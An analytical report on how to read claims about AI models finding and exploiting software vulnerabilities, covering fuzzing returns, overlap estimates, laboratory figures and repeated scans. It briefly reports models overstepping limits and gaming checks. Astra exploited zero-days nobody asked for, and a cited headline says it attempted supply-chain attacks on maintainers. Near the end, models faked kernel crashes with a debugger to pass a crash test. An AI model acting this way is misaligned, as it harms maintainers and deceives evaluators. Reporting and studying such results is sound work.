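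In a wider test, Böhme ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The estimated total came within 10% of the reference value in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. But nobody knows the real number of paths, so the reference value was the estimate at 100 hours, which guaranteed some of this agreement. The campaigns on libxml2, which reads XML files, are more informative because Böhme continued them. At 48 hours, the average results implied a total of about 9,900 paths. By 800 hours, the fuzzer had found an average of 10,846, and the count showed no sign of levelling off.

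Forecasts of how many paths AFL would find in the next few hours were easier to check, and from 18 hours onwards they were within 2% of the actual number. Early forecasts could be badly wrong because AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, which changes the chance of reaching nearby code. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Forecasts would have the same problem if AI models shared notes during a search.

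### The rising cost of each new bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how quickly the returns diminish. They used more than four years of processor time to run AFL and another fuzzer, LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries each time. If finding one more bug in a day takes twice as many machines, finding five more takes 32 times as many, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many. For three of the six programs they tested with AFL, the number of new paths grew even more slowly.

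Finding the same bugs again takes much less computing than finding new ones. Böhme and Falk calculated that, on a benchmark of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. They divided the recorded times by 512 instead of running 512 machines, so the speed-up follows from their assumption that the machines cooperate perfectly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so finding a new bug would take more computing than they estimated.

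The effort required grows exponentially with the number of bugs found because some bugs are far harder to find than others, which also explains the power law for pass@k. If each tenfold band of difficulty contains about the same number of bugs, each tenfold increase in effort finds about the same number of new ones.

Later evidence shows the same pattern, at least for code coverage. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. Neither result concerns language models, and both describe more effort with the same tool. A different tool changes how hard each bug is to find, so a bug that a fuzzer would reach once in a trillion inputs may be easy for a model that reads the code.

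### Echo's comparison of three models

On 18 November 2026, Echo, the security company that had questioned how Anthropic chose candidates for review, published a comparison of three models on the same code. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download. Echo gave each model the same scaffold and one run on each of three open-source projects: two Java libraries from the Maven repository and one JavaScript package from npm. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith (2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*) that the company chose popular libraries designed to read data from untrusted sources.

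The nine runs produced 446 initial findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were reported by only one of the three models, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

The models had rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical, and Echo tried to automatically build a working exploit for each of those. Of the 55 exploits, 31 worked and the issues kept a High rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 failed. Echo's announcement said that 26% of findings held up at High or Critical. That percentage is 31 out of all 121 issues, including those that no model had rated High or Critical. Saggie told Smith that 31 out of 55, or 56%, was the fairer figure.

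| Model | Cost of the three runs | Time | Findings that passed | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | $303 | 198 minutes | 25 | $12.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 24 minutes | 8 | $3.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | $22 | 174 minutes | 9 | $2.44 |

Claude Mythos had the most passes, but its runs cost 14 times as much as a set of GLM-5.3 runs, and Echo didn't test what GLM-5.3 would find with the same budget. Echo said the costs reflected its own access terms. The ranking changed between projects. GPT-5.6 Sol had six of the seven passes on one Java library, so Claude Mythos had at most one there. On the other library, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two models missed.

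The models' severity ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw in the npm package as Critical, Claude Mythos rated it High, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Echo tested the flaw and rated it Low. The package has more than 350 million downloads a month, so a false alarm could waste many people's time.

None of these is a confirmed finding yet. Echo said that automated validation is no substitute for confirmation by the maintainers, and that the 42 passes may include the same bug more than once. It didn't test anything rated Medium or Low, which excluded a previously known flaw that Claude Mythos had found. GLM-5.3 wrote the test exploits for all three models, although Echo judged it the least reliable of the three at deciding what was exploitable (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). A working exploit is still good evidence of a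 bug, but some of the 13 failures could be real bugs that GLM-5.3 couldn't write an exploit for.

Echo works in software supply-chain security, so it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its co-founder Eylam Milner told Mitchell that running several models is "only the beginning" and that companies must then deliver fixes across thousands of software components. Echo did call the study a controlled comparison rather than a comprehensive benchmark, and the counts are useful whatever its motives.

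### How many issues do Echo's counts imply?

Counting an issue once for each model that reported it gives 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143 reports. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a further report is new is 100/143, or about 70%. With so few models, this is a little high, because it is the chance that an issue reported by one model is missing from the other two lists, and a fourth model's reports would be compared with three lists. The formula Böhme used for forecasts suggests that about 28 of its roughly 48 reports would be new, or 58%.

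The basic Chao formula gives an estimate of 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 missed issues, for a total of 371. When there are few samples, a correction multiplies the estimate of missed issues by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. If each model counts as one sample, n is 3, which lowers the estimate to 167 missed issues and the total to about 288. Even if every assumption held, the usual 95% interval around 288 would run from about 213 to 423.

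False positives inflate the estimate because the formula counts every reported issue as a real bug. They also tend to come from only one model, and such issues affect the estimate most. In Echo's tests, 13 of 55 findings (24%) failed. If the same share of all 121 issues were false and each false one came from a single model, 92 real issues would remain, 71 of them reported once. The Chao estimate would then fall from 288 to 176, a drop of almost 40% from removing about a quarter of the issues.

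Mistakes in matching reports have a similar effect. Two models may describe one bug so differently that a reviewer counts it twice. If ten of the 100 single-model issues were really five bugs, each reported by two models, the estimate would be 224.

The formula also treats the three models as interchangeable. Smith describes a flaw in the npm package that lets a 512-byte input crash a program. Only Claude Mythos found it. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. If each model is good at finding a different kind of bug, their lists will overlap very little even when few bugs remain, and the Chao figure is no longer a lower bound. Other research also suggests models have different strengths. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) reports on a study of 11 models by Kouliaridis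 and colleagues, in which no model reliably beat the rest across different types of code.

Differences in how hard bugs are to find have the opposite effect. Bugs that none of the models has a realistic chance of finding don't affect the counts, so the true total could be far above 288.

These possibilities can't be told apart from the overlap alone. The table shows three imaginary situations and the average result that each would produce.

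| Situation | Total issues | Found by one model | Found by two | Found by all three | Average share found per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has the same 16.6% chance of finding any issue | 288 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 17% |
| Each model finds 80% of its own third of the issues and 9.5% of the rest | 145 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 33% |
| As in the first row, plus 1,000 issues that each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding | 1,288 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 4% |

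All three match Echo's counts. In the first, the models are equally able, but their lists barely overlap because each model finds only a sixth of the issues, at random. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that models specialise. Echo's results for individual projects are better evidence that they do, but it's impossible to tell a model's habits from luck with one run per model, because identical scans by the same model can return different findings. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and considers the variation between runs more useful than the ranking of the models.

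Saggie warns that a defender who relies on one model may never see a bug that an attacker finds with another. This holds in all three situations, as long as the unmatched issues are real. That alone isn't a reason to buy a second model, since a second run of the first might add just as many new bugs.

The overlap also doesn't show what share of the bugs any one model finds. The average model found 48 issues, which is a third of the total in the second situation and about a twenty-fifth in the third. An evaluator can measure this share more directly by including bugs whose locations are already known, which work like the tagged fish. If a model finds 6 of 20 known bugs and 15 unknown ones that maintainers confirm, a first estimate is that it finds 30% of bugs and that the code held about 50 unknown ones. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because bugs that someone has already found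 are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

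## What the laboratories reported and how many runs lay behind it

Success rates, costs and estimates of missed bugs depend on counts that usually only the laboratory has. Anthropic published some of these counts when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI has made similar claims about its own systems but has given different counts, so the two companies' claims are hard to compare.

### The OpenBSD campaign

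Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000. The most critical vulnerability it found was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, the campaign produced one finding for every 20 to 40 runs, rather than one in a thousand. The success rate for the famous flaw may also be higher than one in a thousand, because the runs were spread over different files and perhaps only one started in the right place. In that case, the model succeeded in its only attempt. The 95% confidence interval for one success in one run is 2.5% to 100%, which rules out very little. Even that interval is too generous to the model, because people ask about this file only because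 a run succeeded there.

A total of $20,000 works out to $417 per finding if there were 48 findings, or $833 if there were 24. Unlike the $50 for the successful run, these figures include the cost of failed runs. They are still rough, because $20,000 is an upper limit and "several dozen" is imprecise. Taking it to mean three to six dozen gives $278 to $556 per finding.

The price also leaves out human review, which *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* counts as part of the cost of each validated finding. Suppose the model produced 40 candidates for $20,000, an expert spent four hours checking each one at $150 an hour, and 30 were real. The checking would add $24,000 and raise the cost from $500 per unchecked candidate to $1,467 per validated finding. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of the OpenBSD findings were real or how long the checking took.

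An average also treats all findings as equally valuable. If no other finding was as serious as the 27-year-old flaw, a buyer who wanted only a flaw that serious would have had to pay for the whole campaign.

### FFmpeg, FreeBSD and Linux

Carlini and colleagues report running the model on FFmpeg several hundred times, at a cost of roughly $10,000. They say that it found several important vulnerabilities, three of which the maintainers had fixed in version 8.1. They give neither the total number of vulnerabilities nor the exact number of runs, so readers cannot calculate how many vulnerabilities the model found per run. They had not yet encountered a false positive, which they attribute to AddressSanitizer. The FFmpeg bug they describe in detail is not critical, and they think it would be hard to exploit. They emphasise that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years, so they evidently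 did not choose which bugs to describe by severity alone.

In FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found a more serious flaw, 17 years old, that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running NFS, a file-sharing service. It also wrote a working exploit. This took several hours of scanning hundreds of files, but Carlini and colleagues don't report the number of runs or the cost. They mention that an outside research company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, while Mythos Preview needed none. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview can work more independently, but the two teams used different setups and neither team's number of attempts is known, so the difference may not be due entirely to the model.

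Carlini and colleagues also report that, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found a number of flaws that let an attacker write to memory out of bounds, many of which could be triggered remotely. The kernel's other defences kept the model from exploiting any of them. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.1% after 3,000 failures, but only if every scan had a fair chance of producing an exploit, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many scans got far enough to try. The model did better at local attacks, where the attacker already has an account on the machine. It built nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four vulnerabilities, out of an unknown number of attempts.

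Carlini and colleagues describe more of the selection process for a test on known Linux bugs. They started with 100 memory-corruption vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and asked Mythos Preview to pick the ones that looked exploitable. It picked 40 and tried to write an exploit for each. More than half of the attempts succeeded. Carlini and colleagues described the two exploits they thought best demonstrated the model's abilities.

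The model therefore succeeded on over 50% of the bugs it attempted, or at least 21% of the original list, since nobody tested the 60 bugs it passed over. In a few cases it referred to published exploit walkthroughs, so it may have relied partly on memory for some successes. One of the two exploits described took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues don't say how much the failed attempts cost.

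### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

The test on roughly 7,000 entry points gives a better comparison between models. Anthropic regularly runs its models on the same collection of about a thousand open-source projects, so it did not choose the targets to suit Mythos Preview. The results also include the failures.

Mythos Preview's 595 crashes in the two mildest grades amount to 8.5% of the entry points. It reached the most serious grade, complete control of the program, ten times, or at 0.14% of entry points (95% interval about 0.07% to 0.26%). Opus 4.6 never reached that grade, which puts its rate below about 0.04%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten successes are too few to estimate its size well.

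These calculations treat the entry points as independent, which is doubtful. Each project has about seven, and several may lead to the same faulty code, so 595 crashes could come from far fewer bugs. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of the test. Each model had only one run per entry point, so we can't tell how much either would gain from more attempts.

In CyberGym, a benchmark with a similar design, a model must reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions of each weakness. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that, with one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Chance would typically move each score by only about one percentage point, so the improvement is real, but it is much smaller than the ninetyfold difference in the Firefox test.

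### The 181 Firefox exploits

That ninetyfold difference comes from trials described in the system card. Anthropic had sorted the known Firefox crashes into 50 categories, and in each trial the model was given one category as a starting point for an exploit that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.8% of its trials.

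The model could search the whole collection and choose the most promising crash. Almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. The test is therefore much closer to repeated attempts at two bugs than to 250 attempts spread over 50. In total, Anthropic counts four distinct bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

The 250 trials are plenty for measuring how reliably each model can exploit this particular collection. The 95% interval for the success rate is 67% to 78% for Mythos Preview and below 3% for Opus 4.6. But the effective sample is much smaller for measuring how many different bugs each model can exploit. Mythos Preview exploited three bugs that Opus 4.6 couldn't. If each of those bugs had been equally likely to be exploited by either model alone, the chance of Mythos Preview alone exploiting all three would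 have been one in eight. A different version of Firefox might contain no bug as easy to exploit as the two easiest in this one, and Mythos Preview's success rate could then be far below 72%.

Anthropic tested this by removing the two bugs and repeating the trials. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two bugs than with them. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 recognised the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them, and so neglected others it could have used. Two bugs in the collection can therefore raise or lower a model's score. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the second version, especially because its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 still lists Firefox 147 among the evaluations on which it compares its models.

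### How 112 Firefox bugs became 22 vulnerabilities

The crashes came from an earlier campaign. Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that all 112 were true positives.

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* classes only 22 of the 112 bugs as security-sensitive, 14 of them high-severity. Some of the other 90 were assertion failures, in which a program stops because an internal check has failed, and these overlapped with what fuzzers usually find. The model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not uncovered. Press coverage kept the two totals separate, as in the headline of Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

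| What counts as a success | Number | Share of the 112 reports | Share of about 6,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real bug | 112 | 100% | 1.9% |
| A security vulnerability | 22 | 20% | 0.37% |
| A high-severity vulnerability | 14 | 12.5% | 0.23% |

All three rows are accurate. A team that wants to fix every crash would use the first, while a security team with little time would care more about the other two. After seeing a few checked reports, Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send all its crashes in bulk, even if Anthropic wasn't sure they mattered for security, so the 20% doesn't mean that four reports in five were false alarms. Still, readers who see "true positive" in an article about vulnerabilities will probably assume that the model found 112 vulnerabilities. AddressSanitizer can confirm that a memory error happened, but the maintainer still has to decide whether it is a security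 problem.

The definition also affects the estimated cost. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the Firefox bugs into exploits with Opus 4.6. Two attempts succeeded, or about $2,000 per exploit. Anthropic concluded that finding a vulnerability is an order of magnitude cheaper, which would mean about $200, but did not say what the search had cost. At $200 each, the search would have cost $4,400 for the 22 vulnerabilities or $22,400 for the 112 bugs.

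Mozilla later ran Mythos Preview itself. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 271 bugs that the model identified and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases a high rating on symptoms such as a memory error reported by AddressSanitizer and usually doesn't build an exploit, so a high rating doesn't mean that a working attack exists.

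The twelvefold difference between Mythos Preview's 271 vulnerabilities and Opus 4.6's 22 can't be attributed to the model alone, because Mozilla's engineers had built a new scaffold on top of their fuzzing system and improved it over many rounds, with advice from the people fixing the bugs. The engineers also chose which files and functions to search. Mozilla had used Opus 4.6 with this scaffold first and found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, but it didn't publish the number, which would have been a fairer comparison with the 271. It also gave no run count, cost or number of rejected candidates for either model.

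Counting CVE records instead of vulnerabilities would put Opus 4.6 ahead of Mythos Preview. The 22 vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6 received 22 records. Mozilla groups bugs that it finds internally, so the 271 found with Mythos Preview share three records with 45 bugs that Mozilla found in other ways.

### OpenAI's claims for Aardvark and Codex Security

In 2025, OpenAI began a private trial of Aardvark, a system that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and checks new changes as programmers make them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the system found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects. A test with known bugs can measure what a search misses, but OpenAI didn't say how many bugs there were. The 95% interval would be 74% to 99% if Aardvark found 23 out of 25, and 89% to 94% if it found 460 out of 500. OpenAI also left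 out the number of false alarms, the number of runs and the cost. Planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result may also depend on what share of the bugs were planted. OpenAI reported ten vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers in open-source software, but didn't say how many projects it had searched.

In March 2026, OpenAI renamed the system Codex Security and gave larger numbers. Over 30 days, it had scanned more than 1.2 million commits, which are recorded changes to code, and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or fewer than one per hundred commits. OpenAI presented the rarity of critical findings as a sign that the system kept noise low, but a system can flag very few commits and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. To judge the noise, a reader would need to know how many of the 11,353 findings somebody had checked and how many were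 real.

OpenAI said that the false positive rate fell by more than half across all projects during the trial. A fall from 80% to 35% and a fall from 10% to 4% would both fit that description, but the first would leave a security team with many more false alarms to check. OpenAI also mentioned 14 CVE identifiers for flaws in open-source projects. These probably include the ten it had reported for Aardvark, so the two totals shouldn't be added together.

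According to OpenAI, Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits by June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically marked over 500,000. A fix is better evidence than an unchecked finding because somebody thought the problem was worth changing the code for, so the evidence here is mainly the 70,000 that people marked. Calculating a success rate would also require the total number of findings, including those that users dismissed.

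### OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 high-severity flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 39.0% on this test and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may explain some of Astra's drop from 100%, but the newer flaws may also be harder or the scoring different.

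Neither score corresponds to a whole number of flaws out of 20, since 39% would be 7.8 of them. OpenAI may have averaged over repeated attempts. Ten attempts at each flaw would produce exactly these percentages if Astra succeeded 78 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 23 times, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the test how many attempts it made. It has been clearer about repeated attempts on another benchmark, SRE-Bench, for which noze lists Astra's success rate as 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

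Anthropic has reported ExploitBench results more fully. For 41 known vulnerabilities, it published the best result from three trials, the average over all trials and the amount spent. Comparing the best result with the average shows how much a model's score depends on counting only its best attempt. The benchmark's creators also checked the transcripts.

During the test on V8 flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. OpenAI also describes separate expert-led assessments in which Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives timings from OpenAI's system card. The browser attack took 29 hours on a version without some of the usual defences, then another 12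 hours on the normal release. The operating system attack took up to 12 hours. These timings are useful evidence of what Astra can do, but they don't show how many copies were running or how many attempts failed.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 (38%) of a fixed set of 226 challenges on real software and devices, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The challenges were grouped by predicted difficulty, and neither model solved any in the hardest group. The predictions were not very accurate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones.

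Irregular doesn't say how many attempts each model had at a challenge. If a challenge counted as solved after one success in several attempts, the 38% and 15% are pass@k scores with an unknown k. Irregular adds that successful runs were much cheaper with Astra, assuming both models cost the same per token. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, this comparison leaves out failed runs.

### The numbers side by side

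The table lists the main claims and the totals published with them. "Not given" means the account of the result doesn't include the figure.

| System and target | Reported successes | Runs or targets | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | One critical flaw and several dozen other findings | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 |
| Mythos Preview, FFmpeg | "Several" important vulnerabilities, three fixed | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 |
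| Mythos Preview, remote attacks on Linux | None | Several thousand scans | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, known Linux flaws | More than 20 exploits | 40 flaws tried, from a list of 100 | Under $2,000 for one exploit |
| Mythos Preview, open-source entry points | 595 milder crashes, ten complete takeovers | About 7,000 runs | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, Firefox 147 exploits | 181 exploits, nearly all using two bugs | 250 runs | Not given |
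| Opus 4.6, Firefox search | 112 bugs, including 22 vulnerabilities | Nearly 6,000 files, runs not given | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 search | 271 bugs | Not given | Not given |
| Aardvark, test projects | 92% of known and planted flaws | Not given | Not given |
| Codex Security, first 30-day count | 11,353 critical and high-severity findings | 1.2 million commits, runs not given | Not given |
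| GPT-6 Astra, browser and operating system | One working attack on each | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's challenges | 86 solved | 226 challenges, attempts not given | Not given |

The denominators are in different units, so dividing one column by the other doesn't produce comparable rates. A commit may change a single line, while a run on OpenBSD could cost up to $50 to examine one file. Even the two Firefox searches don't have comparable rates, because Anthropic counted files and Mozilla published no total. Only the OpenBSD and FFmpeg rows cover searches for unknown bugs and give both a run count and a total cost, but neither gives an exact number of findings.

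## What happens when the same scan is run again

The laboratories' published accounts rarely show how much of a result would recur if someone repeated the campaign. In 2026 several research groups tested this by giving a model the same code, prompt and scaffold at least twice and comparing the reports. The runs often produced similar numbers of findings, but the findings themselves differed considerably.

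### Similar totals, different findings

*The History Is the Detector* reports the longest series of identical scans. Researchers at IBM tested a scanner on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. The scanner uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to list suspicious places in the code, removes the clearly harmless ones, and has a model judge each one that remains. All ten scans gave OpenAI's gpt-5-mini the same 8,115 places in the same batches, so any difference between scans had to come from the model's judgements.

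The ten scans together produced 243 different findings, and the average scan contained only 55% of them. The totals alone would not show this variation, because every scan reported a similar number of findings, between 125 and 147.

The model gave 93% of the 8,115 places the same verdict in every scan. Nearly all of those places were labeled harmless each time, so the list of findings could still change from one scan to the next. Because most code is harmless, an agreement rate that includes all of it will usually be high.

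A stable success rate can hide the same problem. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four plugins, or add-ons, for the website system WordPress. Each plugin had one known vulnerability for the models to find. The study gave each model 20 combinations of plugin and prompt, using five prompts, and ran each one three times. In each run, Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in seven of the 20 combinations (35%), but it had the same outcome in all three runs for only half of the combinations.

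Other models' rates varied more. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55%, 70% and 65%, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 50%, 35% and 60%. A team that ran the test only once could have put MiniMax five or 35 points behind Claude, depending on which repeat it ran.

### Where the differences come from

The Pillow experiment had 1,087 cases in which a scan lacked a finding that at least one other scan had reported. In 98% of them, the model had examined the same place in the code and classified it as harmless. In the rest, it gave no verdict. None of the missing findings resulted from a software failure, so more reliable engineering wouldn't have prevented them.

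The changes were also clustered by request. When the same rule flags several places in one file, the scanner puts them into a single request. The model switched between "bug" and "false alarm" on 509 places, which belonged to only 153 of the 1,345 requests. Verdicts within a request tended to change together, while those in different requests changed independently. One different judgement can therefore add or remove several findings, and an evaluator who treats each finding as a separate observation will overestimate the amount of data.

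A single scan gives some indication of which findings would recur. Sometimes the model judged the same place to be a bug more than once within a scan, for instance because more than one rule had flagged it. Of these findings, 73% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16% of those judged to be a bug only once.

### How much of the list one run recovers

The Pillow scans used one model on one target. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) compared 24 setups, running each twice on a gateway that passes requests to language models. Each setup paired a model with a program for operating it. The researchers withheld the gateway's name because its vulnerabilities weren't public, which also makes it unlikely that the models had memorised them. Before comparing the scans, they merged duplicate findings and reviewed the findings, partly by reading the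 source code and partly by trying to trigger the flaws. The 48 scans found 265 distinct security flaws that passed this review.

The researchers found that 35% to 83% of the combined list appeared in both runs, depending on the setup. They also report that an average run recovered 68% to 91% of the combined list. These figures look much better but contain the same information, because if two runs share a fraction J of their combined list, each contains (1 + J)/2 of it on average. A 35% overlap therefore gives 68%, and two runs with nothing in common would still recover an average of 50% each.

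GLM-5.3, which found the most flaws, averaged 121 per run and found 160 across its two runs. Both runs found 82 of those 160, and a second run added about 39. The Linux kernel experiment in *Patch-to-PoC* was somewhat more repeatable. Its first two runs reproduced 63 different bugs, 71% of them in both runs.

Variation of this size makes it hard to compare scaffolds. Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether a more detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions connect would help. Severity-weighted findings rose by 86% for the small model Gemma-4-31B, 20% for Composer-2.5, and 2% for GPT-5.5. But with the simplest prompt, the number of security findings could change by a third between identical runs. They attribute the 2% to noise. Composer's 20% comes from averaging two runs per setting, so it could also be partly due to chance.

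### Findings that recur and findings that don't

If real bugs came back every time and false alarms did not, repeating a scan would be a simple way to tell them apart. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this idea in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They ran five configurations of Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications, for a total of 250 runs. They compared the reports with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a rule-based analysis tool that gives the same output each time.

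The models' reports included 158 findings that matched Snyk Code's, counting each configuration separately. Of these, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that did not match, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared just once.

The real gap is probably smaller than 85% against 14%, because repeat findings were counted differently in the two groups. A report matched Snyk Code if it named the same type of vulnerability, even in a different file. An extra finding counted as recurring only if the type, file and line number were all the same. So if a model pointed to line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, the two reports might count as one recurring match if Snyk Code had reported that type of flaw, or as two separate extras if it had not.

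Snyk also sells Snyk Code, the tool that supplied the reference list. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that the list isn't a complete record of the real vulnerabilities, and that Snyk Code's 100% score only means it reproduced its own findings.

Two of the applications show why recurrence is weak evidence that a finding is real. In one, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The function only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In the other, all 25 runs again reported SQL injection that was not on Snyk Code's list, but the researchers think the models were probably right. Because the runs agreed in both cases, it took reading the code to tell the false alarm from the likely bug.

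Misses can recur too. Claude Opus 4.6, on its High setting, had perfectly stable scores on the second application. It also missed every path traversal flaw on the reference list, in every run. (Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use.)

The table compares the experiments. The averages for Snyk come from the published counts of how many findings appeared in one, two, three, four or five runs.

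| Experiment | Runs | Average per run | All runs together | In every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, gpt-5-mini | 10 | 134 | 243 | 56 (23%) |
| Gateway, GLM-5.3 | 2 | 121 | 160 | 82 (51%) |
| Linux kernel, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 2 | 54 | 63 | 45 (71%) |
| Snyk, findings that matched | 5 | 139 to 153 | 158 | 134 (85%) |
| Snyk, extra findings | 5 | 71 | 161 | 22 (14%) |

The last column isn't directly comparable between rows, because a finding has more chances to drop out of ten runs than out of two.

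### Why pooling runs can lower the true positive rate

Pooling the reports from several runs can raise but not lower the number of real bugs found. It also adds false alarms, which may accumulate faster. The first run usually finds the bugs that the model detects easily, so later runs add few of these. False alarms caused by one-off misreadings differ between runs, so each run adds new ones.

Suppose a program contains ten easy bugs, each with an 80% chance of turning up in a run, and ten hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Every run also repeats the same two false alarms and adds four new ones. The table shows the average results.

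| What the team reviews | Real bugs found, out of 20 | False alarms | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 9.0 | 6 | 60% |
| Everything from five runs | 14.1 | 22 | 39% |
| Only reports that appear in at least two of the five runs | 10.7 | 2 | 84% |

With one run, the team checks 15 candidates to find nine real bugs, or about 1.7 checks per bug. The other four runs add 21 candidates and five real bugs, or about four checks per bug. The extra checking may still be worthwhile if the bugs are dangerous.

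Keeping only the reports that recur gives a list with far fewer false alarms, but it discards most of what the extra runs found. Five runs find about four of the hard bugs, and on average fewer than one of those appears more than once. The two false alarms that appear in every run also stay on the list. A team that wants a short, reliable list should favour recurring findings, but a team looking for bugs others have missed should also keep those that appear only once.

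Snyk's figures show a similar fall. In one round of scans by all five configurations, about two thirds of the findings matched the reference list. After five rounds, about half did (158 of 319). Some of the extra findings were real, so the true positive rate may have fallen by less.

The effect also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its Medium setting, the matching share fell from between 53% and 64% in an average round to 37.5% when all five rounds were pooled. The four additional rounds added at most six matches and at least 33 extras. Claude Opus 4.6 on Medium found the same 25 matches in every round and only five extras in total, so pooling its runs did little harm but added no matches.

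The Pillow experiment doesn't show how the true positive rate changed, because the repeated scans stopped before the stage at which the scanner tests its findings on the running program. All 243 findings are therefore unchecked candidates. *The History Is the Detector* estimates that unlimited repeats would produce about 302, but this total also counts false alarms along with real bugs. The scanner did test findings from 14 other projects. Of 2,125, it obtained evidence from the running program for 644, rejected 1,099, and left 382 undecided. If Pillow is similar, many of its 243 findings are wrong, though that wouldn't show whether findings that appeared only once are wrong more often.

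Pooling results from repeated runs is much safer when a crash test checks each result. In *Patch-to-PoC*, an attempt succeeded only if it crashed the kernel, so a second run could add successes without giving people many more reports to judge. But in four cases, the model produced a fake crash by using a debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. The researchers found these cases and counted them as failures.

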